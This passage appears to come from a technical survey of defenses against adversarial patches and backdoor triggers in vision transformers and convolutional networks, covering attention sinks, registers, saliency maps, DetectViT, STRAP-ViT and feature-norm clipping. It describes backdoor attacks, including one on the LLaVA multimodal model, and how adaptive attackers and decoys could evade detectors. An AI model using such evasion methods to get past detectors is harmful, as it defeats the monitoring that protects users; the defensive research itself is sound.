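Unaltered photographs can mislead an attention detector because they can contain attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that receive a large share of attention but contribute little to the task. In ViTs, sinks tend to be background squares, often near the edge of the image. Researchers often put test patches near the edge too. Karmon and colleagues used the bottom right corner, and Lovisotto and colleagues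 used the top left. Position alone is therefore a poor way to tell a sink from a patch.

A common way to find sinks is almost the same calculation as the attention alarm. It labels token j a sink when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij} > \tau\,\mu$$

where μ is the average of these column sums over all N tokens and τ is a threshold. The weights in each row add up to 1, so μ always equals 1, and no column sum can exceed N. Su and colleagues mention 1,000 as an example of τ. No token in a 197-token ViT could reach that value, so anyone borrowing this rule for images has to choose a much lower threshold. At any threshold, though, the rule picks out bright columns, and it cannot distinguish a sink from a patch that produces one.

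The usual explanation for sinks is that softmax makes every token distribute exactly 100% of its attention, even in a head that has nothing useful to read from the image. The network can send the spare attention to a token with a very small value vector, which adds almost nothing to the output.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied closely related tokens in DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels. In its largest model, most output tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. In a 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel squares, that would be about six of the 256 tokens. An adversarial patch covering 2% of the image has the area of about five squares, so a clean image can contain roughly as many outlier tokens as a small patch would fill.

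These tokens appeared on squares that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained.

| What the linear model predicts from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet label | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft type | 17.1% | 79.1% |
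| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own squares and gained information about the whole image. A classifier could identify the aircraft in a picture far better from a high-norm token in a patch of empty sky than from an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative squares to store this global information.

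This storage also weakens the link between attention and location. If the class token attends to a sky token that has already collected evidence about the aircraft, the attention map highlights the sky even though the evidence came from the aircraft. An adversarial patch could presumably influence a background token in a middle layer that the class token attends to later. The final attention map would then highlight an unaltered part of the image. This remains a hypothesis about attacks because the linear models were trained on clean images, but it is a reason to examine attention in more than the last layer.

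Sinks can cause false alarms or missed attacks, depending on the detector's threshold. If the threshold is low, sinks in clean images trigger the alarm. Raising it enough to avoid this makes the detector miss any patch that draws less attention than a typical sink. A defense that uses no threshold and always masks the few most attended tokens may mask the sinks instead of the patch.

### What happens when a defense masks a sink

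Masking a sink may not be harmless, even though the sink carries little information about its own square. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) uses interventions on large ViTs to distinguish NOP sinks, which do almost nothing and are named after the "no operation" instruction in computing, from broadcast sinks, which send a similar update to many tokens.

For a NOP sink, replacing the value vector with zero had little effect on the final image tokens, but removing the attention to it was disruptive. The four-token formula suggests why. If a sink with a value near zero holds 60% of the attention, deleting it and rescaling the remaining attention multiplies the contributions of all the other tokens by 2.5, so a head that should add almost nothing adds a strong signal.

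For a broadcast sink, both interventions substantially changed the later representations. The other tokens use information in the sink's value vector, so a defense cannot safely zero it either.

A defense that deletes tokens or blocks attention to them can therefore disturb clean predictions if those tokens are sinks of either kind. Su and colleagues also report that removing sinks severely degrades ViTs. Zeroing a suspicious token's value while leaving attention to it in place would be safer for NOP sinks, but the designer must first know which kind of sink the token is.

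Masking can also create a new high-attention token. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that when the original high-norm tokens are removed, other suitable tokens can take their place. A defense that repeatedly masks the token with the most attention until none stands out may therefore keep masking clean background. The study also found that sinks stand out more clearly in the class token's attention than in the average attention from all tokens, so an alarm that uses only the class token's attention may be especially prone to reacting to sinks.

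### Which models have the problem

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, and only after about a third of training. They found none in the original DINO model. Using a small ViT does not guarantee that a detector will avoid these tokens, however, because they also appeared in the "Base" sizes of two other families, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the work on more models. They found outliers in the small DeiT-III model as well. OpenCLIP's Base model had about as many outliers as its much larger Huge model, or more, so size alone is a poor guide to how many outliers a model has.

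They also found that some tokens in the large DINOv2 model dominated the class token's attention although their output vectors had ordinary norms. A filter that discards every high-norm token to exclude sinks would miss these. It could also discard real patches, since Yu and colleagues found that patch tokens tend to have unusually large norms in the early layers.

Layer depth may be more helpful. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, the high-norm tokens separated from the others at around layer 15. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports a similar shift, in which the class token acts less as a sink in deeper layers and image squares take on that role. If a model follows this pattern, an image square that already draws very high attention in the first few layers is more suspicious than one that starts to do so halfway through. The evidence comes from clean images in a few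 model families, so a designer has to measure the pattern layer by layer in each model before relying on it.

### Register tokens

A register is an extra token that the designer adds to the input. Like the class token, it doesn't correspond to any square of the image. The network can store information in it during processing and discards it at the output. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models with registers, and the high-norm outliers disappeared from the image tokens. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps. They used four in their other experiments because some tasks improved further.

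Registers caused almost no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on DINOv2 features went from 84.3% to 84.8%, DeiT-III stayed at 84.7%, and OpenCLIP went from 78.2% to 78.1%. LOST, a method that finds objects from a ViT's features without labels, is a more relevant test for localization. On the VOC 2007 photographs, registers raised its score from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III. They lowered it slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner-looking maps do not always improve localization.

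An attention-based detector should work better when background patches stop attracting attention, because clean images then contain fewer patches with unusually high attention. However, these experiments measured performance on ordinary vision tasks and did not report false positive rates for such a detector. Testing this would require running the same detector on matched models with and without registers.

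*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found that registers take over most of the attention that sinks previously drew, and that both NOP and broadcast sinks reappear among the registers. An attention detector therefore has to exclude registers when searching for the token that receives the most attention, or it will flag a register in nearly every image. But a register that broadcasts information to the whole image could still spread a patch's influence, and masking that register would disrupt the network without removing the patch.

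Many deployed models have no registers, and retraining a large ViT is expensive. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to add them without retraining. The method identifies a small set of neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits their activations when the model runs, so that an extra, untrained token takes on the high norms. The reported performance is comparable to that of trained registers. A defender can therefore add registers to an existing model before calibrating a detector on it.

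### Saliency maps measure something else

Convolutional networks have no attention weights, so many defenses for them use saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the image matters to a given label. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, takes the feature maps from a late layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map, adds them up, and keeps the positive values. A high value on the final map is closer to a measure of influence than an attention weight is, so one might hope it would be harder for an attacker to manipulate.

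Researchers have disagreed about whether high attention marks the harmful region since the first patch attacks. Brown and colleagues argued that their sticker worked because it was so salient to the network that the network ignored the rest of the scene. Karmon and colleagues' results did not fit this explanation. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tested the explanation on patches designed to be hard to see. Their attack, also called IAP, chooses a position where changes are effective but inconspicuous, then limits how visible the changes are. They attacked two convolutional networks and two Swin transformers, and counted how often the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell outside the patch.

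The attention peak missed the harmful region in 53.70% of cases on ResNet-50, 81.30% on Swin Base, and 72.15% and 73.11% on the other two networks. A defense that masks the area around the peak would therefore usually mask the wrong place.

The patches covered 14% of the image, so a pixel chosen at random would fall inside one about 14% of the time. On Swin Base, the map's peak was inside the patch in 18.7% of cases, only slightly more often than chance. On ResNet-50 it was inside in 46.3%, so the map did contain some information about the patch's location. Even the ResNet-50 figure may overstate how useful the map is, because the attack uses a Grad-CAM map of the original image to help choose where to put the patch, and some peaks may have been there before the attack.

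Dutta and Zhang also ran two defenses on ResNet-50 that locate patches with saliency maps, Jujutsu and an earlier method, DW. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's label. Google Patch is the attack by Brown and colleagues. GDPA blends its patch into the image, and MPGD limits how far each pixel inside the patch may change.

| Attack | No defense | Jujutsu | DW |
|---|---|---|---|
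| Google Patch | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| LaVAN | 100.0% | 0.3% | 54.0% |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 94.0% | 1.3% |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 95.1% | 79.0% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 99.8% | 89.8% |

Jujutsu stopped nearly every conspicuous patch and almost none of the blended or faint ones. With IAP, nearly half of the peaks on this network were inside the patch, yet Jujutsu stopped almost none of the attacks, so later steps of the defense must have failed too. Dutta and Zhang made the patches before applying the defenses and did not optimize against them. The evasion came from making the patch less visible, which an attacker might also do to avoid human attention. However, IAP needs a larger patch to succeed as often. On Swin Base, it succeeded 99.4% of the time when the patch covered 14% of the image, but 72.2% when it covered 2%.

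An attack can also target the explanation. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) presents A-SAGE, an attack that makes a ViT give a wrong label and changes the map meant to explain that label. In one example, the network labels an espresso "eggnog" and the map highlights the pale froth, which looks like a sensible reason for the mistake. A person reviewing the map might accept the label as an ordinary error.

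Zheng and colleagues compared the explanation maps before and after the attack using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when their patterns are unrelated. The scores clustered around 0 on every network where they had full access to the weights, which is good evidence that the original explanation disappeared. But a map of pure noise could also score 0, so the scores are not evidence that the new explanation was convincing. The claim that the false explanations are coherent depends on the example pictures.

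A-SAGE changes every pixel by a small amount, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, so it is not a localized attack. It leaves open whether a small patch could rewrite a whole explanation map equally well. The attack still matters for alarms based on attention, because part of it spreads attention more evenly over the image. This is the opposite of the pattern that would trigger an alarm designed to detect a single token with very high attention.

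False explanations may leave detectable traces. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (2025) describes AdViT, another attack that misleads both a ViT and the model that interprets it with changes too faint to see. It also discusses a possible detector that uses an image network and a gradient-boosting classifier to learn to recognize the manipulated interpretations. Such a detector looks for irregularities in the interpretation map, so it does not need the brightest point to be the cause of the error.

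### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before the work on patches, researchers had already asked whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks that classify text. A word's attention weight often correlated only weakly with other measures of its importance, such as the effect of deleting it. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction.

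Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had produced the replacement weights separately for each text and apart from the rest of the model, whereas a trained network computes its weights together with everything else. Artificial weights that give the same answer don't show that the network's own weights are meaningless. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, and proposed tests of whether the learned weights carry useful information in a given task.

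The objection about artificial weights doesn't apply to a decoy, because a decoy changes only the image and the trained network computes the misleading weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter's broader point that attention can be informative on average without reliably explaining each prediction still applies to detectors. This limitation may be acceptable in a detector built for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs for which attention doesn't explain the prediction, and a detector that faces attackers has to work on those inputs.

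### Reasons to keep attention as one signal

The first drawback of a decoy for the attacker is that it takes up area. A decoy is a second altered region, and many threat models allow only one region of limited size. If the limit applies to the total area, any square used for the decoy can't be used to cause the error. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small far less often with one adversarial square than with two, so an attacker limited to two squares who used one as a decoy would start at a disadvantage, before counting any effect of the decoy. With printed patches, both stickers also have to be visible to the camera at the same time. Attackers who can alter several regions freely do not face this limit, and a detector needs separate tests against them.

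An attacker who wants to move attention to a chosen place presumably also needs the network's weights or a good substitute for the network. This requirement is a real obstacle when the model is private, but a small one when the system uses a public image encoder.

A decoy also draws attention away from the harmful patch, which weakens the attack. In the four-token example, suppose token 1 had an ordinary weight of 0.10 and the other tokens shared the remaining 0.90 in the same proportions as before. Token 2, the harmful token, would have a weight of 0.56, and the score would be 2.09. Making token 1 a decoy by raising its weight to 0.60 lowers token 2's weight to 0.25 and the score to 0.985, a drop of more than half. Some attacks that barely succeed would therefore fail with a decoy, which fits the finding that decoys preserve much, but not all, of an attack's effect.

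Attention can therefore still contribute to an alarm, as long as the designer first measures the particular model's attention sinks and sets the threshold against them. The regions it highlights are best treated as places to check. If masking the region with the highest attention doesn't change the wrong label, or makes the network more confident in it, the detector should test other regions before reporting where the attack is.

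## Reading other signals inside the network

A detector based on attention magnitude reads one number per image square, and a decoy can raise that number in a harmless place. Researchers have built defenses on three other kinds of signal from the same run of the network: how closely the attention heads agree with each other, how the values inside a single token are distributed, and how strongly a region activates the network. Reading any of these signals takes only one run, whereas masking regions or comparing the image with a reconstruction takes more. The evaluations cover different attacks and networks, so their percentages can't be used to rank the three kinds.

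### Agreement between attention heads

On a clean image, the attention heads in a layer usually attend to different places. Huang and colleagues found that backdoor triggers disturb this pattern in two ways. A conspicuous trigger in one spot makes nearly all the heads in a layer attend to it. A faint trigger spread over the whole image makes some heads concentrate on a few squares while others spread their attention widely.

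Their detector, DetectViT, has one score for each disturbance. For head h in layer l, it takes the weights that the class token gives to the N image tokens and divides them by their sum. The result is a distribution ã over the image squares. The first score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the H heads in a layer, in the layer where that average is highest:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_l \; \frac{2}{H(H-1)} \sum_{h<h'} \frac{\tilde a^{(l,h)} \cdot \tilde a^{(l,h')}}{\|\tilde a^{(l,h)}\|\,\|\tilde a^{(l,h')}\|}$$

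The second score uses entropy, which is low when a few squares hold most of the attention and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all squares receive the same amount. DetectViT computes the entropy of every head and takes the variance across the heads of a layer, again in the layer where it is highest:

$$S_{\text{var}} = \max_l \; \text{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde a_i^{(l,h)} \ln \tilde a_i^{(l,h)}\Big)$$

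Suppose an image has four squares and a layer has two heads. If one head has the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), their cosine similarity is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. If both heads have the first set of weights, the similarity is 1. The largest weight is 0.7 in both cases, so a detector that uses only the largest weight in any head cannot distinguish the two cases.

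Averaging the heads first would separate these two cases, because the brightest square would have an average weight of 0.4 in one and 0.7 in the other. But if both heads had the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the average map would be identical to that of the two disagreeing heads, while the similarity would be 1. The agreement score therefore contains information that averaging loses. Unlike the average map, however, the score doesn't show whether there is a bright spot, because two heads that spread their attention evenly over the whole image also have a similarity of 1.

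For the entropy score, a head with the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94, whichever position gets the 0.7, and a head with four equal weights has an entropy of 1.39. The variance of the entropies is 0 for two heads of the first kind and 0.05 for one head of each kind.

To set the thresholds, the designer runs 64 or 128 clean images through the network and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each score. DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds μ + 3σ for that score. It needs no attacked examples or labels, and the calibration images can come from an unrelated dataset. Because it uses only attention weights, it also works on captioning models, which have no predicted class to monitor.

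Cosine similarity between attention distributions cannot exceed 1, so a designer has to check that the threshold doesn't either. A model with a clean mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.025 would get a threshold of 1.005, and its agreement alarm could never go off. Such values are plausible, since on the model attacked by TrojViT, a backdoor attack in the tests, average agreement in the highest-scoring layer was 0.932 for clean images and 0.982 for triggered ones.

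### How well DetectViT detects backdoors

The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, for the full detector and for each score alone.

| Attack | Model | Trigger | Both scores | Agreement only | Entropy variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | DeiT-Tiny | One square, top left | 100% / 1.58% | 100% / 0.54% | 80.35% / 1.06% |
| TrojViT | DeiT-Small | Several patches, placed using the attention map | 90.80% / 5.94% | 90.40% / 4.22% | 44.20% / 1.76% |
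| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 32-pixel patch, centre | 100% / 0.17% | 100% / 0.02% | 89.52% / 0.16% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96% / 3.00% | 0% / 0% | 96% / 3.00% |

On each of the three attacks with patch triggers, adding the entropy score to the agreement score raises the detection rate by at most 0.4 percentage points and also raises the false positive rate. On BadVision, the agreement score flags nothing, so every detection comes from the entropy score.

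Both perfect detection rates come from triggers that line up with the token grid. BadViT's trigger is the size of one image square and sits in the corner. A 32-pixel patch in the centre of a 224-pixel image exactly fills the middle square of CLIP's 49. A patch that overlaps several squares might split the heads' attention between neighbouring tokens, which would lower the heads' cosine similarity. These results may therefore not carry over to patches in arbitrary positions.

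Older detectors did worse than DetectViT in the same tests. On TrojViT, PatchProc, which rearranges or removes parts of the image and checks whether the predicted label changes, flagged 87.60% of the triggered images and 21.44% of the clean ones. BackdoorIDS, which clusters the image encoder's outputs as it masks more and more of the image, flagged only 5% of the triggered images, because TrojViT plants its backdoor in the classification head rather than the encoder. DetectViT was also the fastest, at 0.012 to 0.023 seconds per image. Most of that time is spent on the forward pass, which the system has to run anyway.

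The false positive rate of 0.17% on BadCLIP depends on the source and number of calibration images. Huang and colleagues obtained it with 128 plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist. With 128 images from any of six other datasets, the rate was between 2.65% and 8.52%, although the detector still flagged every triggered image. The test had 47,500 clean images, so the detector wrongly flagged about 80 of them when calibrated on iNaturalist and about 4,050 when calibrated on the worst dataset. With only 64 iNaturalist images, the rate was 1.12%.

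If a score follows a normal distribution, about 0.135% of clean images exceed μ + 3σ, so two scores should produce a combined false positive rate of at most 0.27%. The rates were much higher for three of the four attacks in the table. The shape of the distribution explains little of the excess, because when Huang and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of the clean test images' own scores, between 99.09% and 99.79% of those scores were within three standard deviations of the mean. It is more likely that the calibration images' scores had a different mean or spread from the test images' scores.

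### From backdoors to adversarial patches

Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT on nine attacks, all of them backdoors. They expect its two scores to respond to anything that influences attention, including adversarial examples, but they didn't test this. As with AtPatch's triggers, the backdoor training may itself have caused the effect on the scores. A patch that works mainly through the value vectors could also leave both scores close to their clean values.

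TrojViT is the closest of the nine to a patch attack on an untampered model. According to Huang and colleagues, it leaves the encoder unmodified, so its optimized patches have to change the attention of an ordinary ViT. It had the lowest detection rate and the highest false positive rate of the three patch triggers in the table. Even these results may overstate how well DetectViT would detect ordinary patches, because TrojViT uses the attention map to place its patches.

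A trigger's appearance doesn't reliably determine which score will detect it. DRUPE is a backdoor attack with a patch trigger, but its training keeps triggered images statistically similar to clean ones inside the encoder. This lowers agreement between heads and raises entropy variance, and almost all detections came from the entropy score. DetectViT flagged 95.57% of DRUPE's triggered images and 4.42% of the clean ones.

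Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the detector and penalize its scores while they train the backdoor.

| Attack | Score the attacker penalized | Triggered images flagged | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | None | 100% | 100% | 83.04 |
| | Agreement | 100% | 99.84% | 81.67 |
| | Both | 100% | 100% | 40.66 |
| BadCLIP | None | 100% | 99.99% | 61.39 |
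| | Agreement | 100% | 99.96% | 61.06 |
| | Both | 0.32% | 14.93% | 61.42 |
| BadVision | None | 96% | 99% | 85.40 |
| | Entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 85.20 |
| | Both | 0% | 11% | 83.00 |

Clean performance is accuracy in percent, except for BadVision, where it is a caption-quality score. Penalizing agreement alone failed to evade the detector because the entropy variance rose instead. Penalizing both scores ruined BadViT's accuracy on clean images and eliminated most of BadCLIP's attack success.

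In the BadVision results, when the attacker penalized entropy variance, the trigger still worked on 35% of images and DetectViT flagged none of them. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can submit an image several times. These results don't fully support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot suppress the two scores without destroying the attack.

TrojViT gave identical results with every penalty because the penalties act on the encoder's training, and TrojViT doesn't change the encoder. These results are therefore not evidence that DetectViT withstands an informed attacker. An attacker who uses an adversarial patch can't retrain the encoder either, and would have to evade the detector by optimizing pixels against both scores. None of the adaptive tests measures this.

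Research on other attacks gives some reason to doubt internal signals. Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, measured how far away each head attends, among other quantities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance in pixels between squares i and j, the attention distance of a head is

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\sum_{ij} a_{ij}\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} a_{ij}}$$

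Lemarchant and colleagues added up how much the attention distance differed from its average on clean images, over all heads and layers. Internal measures such as this one separated clean from attacked images less well than measures of the image itself or of the output probabilities. But they describe an attack as noise added to the image, so their result may be weak evidence about patches. If a patch in one corner drew attention from heads that normally attend to nearby squares, the attention distance of those heads would rise sharply.

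*Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier detector for text that also used differences between heads. For each input, the detector searched for a small set of heads that could reproduce the prediction of BERT, a language model, without the others. Typically 20 to 40 of the 144 heads were enough. Biju and colleagues trained a classifier on which heads remained, on how the prediction changed when they swapped active and inactive heads in the middle layers, and on the predictions from each layer. It distinguished adversarial from ordinary text with 72.6% to 91.8% accuracy on ten datasets. The classifier needs attacked examples for training, and when these covered only a quarter of the eleven attack types, its accuracy on the other types was 57% to 67%. Biju and colleagues left images to future work. DetectViT needs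 neither training on attacks nor a search for a set of heads for every input.

### Token statistics before the first attention layer

Even if an attacker keeps a patch from drawing attention, the patch still has to enter the network as tokens. STRAP-ViT, a defense by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, examines these tokens before the first attention layer, when each token depends only on its position and the pixels in its own square of the image. It assumes that tokens whose squares overlap the patch have different statistics from the rest.

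A token is a vector of several hundred numbers, called channels. STRAP-ViT divides them by a temperature and applies a softmax, which gives a distribution p over the channels. It then compares p with a reference distribution q using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p) - \frac{1}{2}H(q)$$

H is the entropy, so the formula measures how much the entropy of the mixture exceeds the average entropy of the two distributions. With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 nats, when p and q are identical, to at most ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The token's score is the square root of the divergence, which is a distance metric.

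For example, suppose a token has only four channels, with the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the reference is uniform, with 0.25 in each channel. The mixture of the two is (0.475, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175), and its entropy is 1.269. The entropies of the token and the reference are 0.940 and 1.386, with an average of 1.163. The divergence is the mixture's entropy minus this average, or 0.105 nats, and its square root is 0.32.

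Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed that tokens under a patch tend to have higher entropy than the others, but the divergence doesn't depend on the direction of the change. The token in the example has lower entropy than the reference and still gets a positive score, so an attacker cannot evade the detector just by making a patch whose tokens have unusually low entropy.

The paper describes the reference q in two different ways. In the formal derivation, q is the average distribution at the same position over a set of clean images. In the overview, STRAP-ViT compares each token "with respect to all tokens", which suggests that the reference comes from the image itself. The paper also compares the patch with the rest of the image when it describes the adaptive attack.

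Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between these references, which would probably cause different errors. An average over clean photographs may produce high scores across an unusual but harmless image, such as an X-ray. A reference from the same image adapts to such cases, but it may flag a lone bird in an empty sky because the bird's tokens differ from all the others.

The selection rule also has two versions. In the algorithm, STRAP-ViT selects every token whose score exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets on clean images to get a chosen false alarm rate. In the experiments, it instead selects the K tokens with the highest scores, with K fixed at 2, 4 or 8. This second version selects K tokens even in clean images, so a selection doesn't indicate an attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report the model's classification accuracy after the repair but no true or false positive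 rates.

STRAP-ViT repairs the image by changing only the selected tokens. It can limit a token's length, shrink and shift it, or replace it with its softmax. For each token, it picks one or more of these operations at random and applies them in a random order, so an attacker can't prepare the patch for one fixed transformation. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Attack | Side of patch (pixels) | ViT-Base, no defense | ViT-Base, STRAP-ViT | DINOv2, no defense | DINOv2, STRAP-ViT |
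|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Adversarial Patch | 40 | 3.6% | 78.8% | 7.2% | 83.9% |
| | 50 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 5.0% | 83.8% |
| LaVAN | 40 | 7.4% | 79.2% | 13.0% | 83.2% |
| | 50 | 0.3% | 78.5% | 4.1% | 82.2% |
| GDPA | 40 | 31.9% | 77.2% | 37.6% | 81.0% |
| | 50 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 18.7% | 80.6% |

If these figures are correct, STRAP-ViT removes nearly all the damage from patches covering 3–5% of the image. But several other numbers in the paper make them harder to trust. One top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the five most probable, is 100.3%. For RP2, an attack with several patches per image, the results for two, three and four patches match the GDPA results for 40, 45 and 50 pixels in every column. Only the five-patch result, a rise in accuracy from 3.1% to 73.4%, is new. The defense also reportedly raises DINOv2's accuracy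 on clean images by 2.2 points, which is odd because it destroys information.

The stated reason for choosing K doesn't fit the patch sizes either. Chattopadhyay and colleagues want the selected tokens to cover at least half of the patch, and give K = 2 as an example. Each token covers a 16-by-16-pixel square, so two tokens cover 512 pixels, which is at most 32% of a 40-by-40 patch and 20% of a 50-by-50 patch. Even with perfect alignment, covering half would take four tokens for the smaller patch and five for the larger one. Either changing less than half of a patch is enough to stop the attack, or the good results needed a larger K.

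In the comparison with earlier defenses, STRAP-ViT's 78.8% ranks above PatchCleanser's 62.1%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because PatchCleanser's is certified robust accuracy, whereas STRAP-ViT's is accuracy against a particular attack. The closest uncertified defense at the same 40-pixel patch size was ODDR, which looks for unusual segments in the image itself and reached 74.3%.

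Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They found the highest divergence of any token in the clean image, then optimized a patch whose divergence had to stay below that value and that also had to survive the random transformations. This attack reduced accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. That is encouraging, but the loss is much larger than any ordinary patch caused with the defense in place, which suggests that low-divergence patches exist and can do some harm.

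### Over-activation in convolutional networks

The third group of signals is older and comes from convolutional networks. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, so the attacker has to make those features abnormally large to change the label. The defense slides a window over the feature map, finds the region with the most evidence for each class, and masks it before the final classification.

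*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar argument to standard networks such as ResNet50. The network averages the 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors from its last layer and compares the result with a weight vector for each class. A patch mainly affects the grid positions near it, so the vectors there have to be long to outweigh the others in the average.

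How long they must be depends on how far the patch's effect spreads. Let Δf be the change that the patch causes in a feature vector, and let n be the total size of these changes over the grid divided by the largest one. This makes n roughly the number of positions that the patch affects. For a grid of h by w positions, the estimated bound is

$$\frac{\max \|\Delta f\|}{\text{mean}\,\|f\|} > \frac{hw}{\sqrt{2}\,n}$$

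where the mean is over the feature vectors of the clean image. For ResNet50 the bound was 2.2, which corresponds to an n of about 16 out of 49 positions. A successful patch should therefore change at least one vector by more than twice the average vector length. This held for 99.2% of the images tested with patches covering 5% of the area. The bound is an estimate, because the derivation assumes, among other things, that the weight vectors of the two classes are at right angles and that the patch pushes the features in the best possible direction.

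The effect grew with depth in ResNet50. The average ratio was 1.05 in an early block, 1.80 and 2.98 in two later blocks, and 3.39 in the last block. A detector for this kind of network should therefore use signals from a late layer.

The defense inserts a layer that shortens long vectors without changing their direction:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\|f_{ij}\|}\,\min\!\big(\|f_{ij}\|,\; \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big)$$

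The bar denotes the average length over the current feature map, and α is a setting. With α = 2 and an average length of 10, clipping shrinks a vector of length 34 to 20. Yu and colleagues report better robustness to white-box patches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with satisfactory accuracy on clean images. The clipping layer is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through it, which makes the white-box test more meaningful. Like capping attention, clipping doesn't flag attacks, but a detector could use the ratio of the longest vector's length to the average.

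In *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2023) describe Z-Mask, which locates adversarial patches in the inputs to convolutional networks that segment images or detect objects. It uses z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from its mean, to find connected areas of unusual activation in both shallow and deep layers. It then combines these candidate regions using several thresholds and masks the corresponding pixels in the input. Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask with digital and printed patches, and report that it outperformed earlier methods at both finding patches and restoring the network's output, and that it stayed robust against attackers who knew about it.

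The argument that a patch will produce long feature vectors is weaker for segmentation and object detection than for classification. A segmentation network doesn't average the whole image into one vector, so a patch doesn't have to outweigh every other region. A patch that hides a person from an object detector could presumably work by lowering activations, which a search for over-activation would miss.

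The argument doesn't transfer directly to a ViT that reads its label from the class token either, because attention can give one token far more weight than an average would. The same group nevertheless found long vectors under patches in the early layers of ViTs in their 2023 work on restricting attention. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers convolutional networks and related defenses, also aims to control the length of feature vectors.

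A ViT can produce high-norm tokens on clean images. This is a reason to read an early layer rather than a late one, although the patch's effect may be weaker there because it has passed through fewer layers.

Token length is also a poor measure of how much a token can change the prediction. The usual ViT design rescales each token before computing its query, key and value, which removes most of the difference between long and short vectors. A patch token of ordinary length can therefore have a larger value vector than a very long token. To look for patches that act through their value vectors, a designer could measure the length of $a_{ij}v_j$, although a large product can still point in a direction that doesn't affect the label.

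### How a decoy would affect each signal

Neither Huang et al. nor Chattopadhyay et al. tested their defenses against decoys, and Z-Mask and norm clipping predate the decoy experiment. The following predictions are therefore inferences from the formulas.

A decoy that attracts most of the heads should make DetectViT's alarm more likely to go off, because it raises the agreement between them. But DetectViT doesn't report a location. The obvious way to add one is to mark the square on which the heads agree, which would mark the decoy instead of the actual attack.

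Two attracting regions could also defeat the alarm. Suppose six of a layer's twelve heads attend almost entirely to one region and the other six to another. Of the 66 pairs of heads, 30 have a similarity near 1 and 36 have a similarity near 0, for an average of about 0.45. In the patch-trigger experiments, the average for clean images in the highest-scoring layer was between 0.84 and 0.93. The entropy variance would also be near zero, because every head is equally concentrated. DetectViT flags only high scores, so it would not flag this image if the pattern held in every layer. An attacker may not be able to steer heads separately by changing only pixels, but a designer can guard against this by also flagging unusually low agreement between heads.

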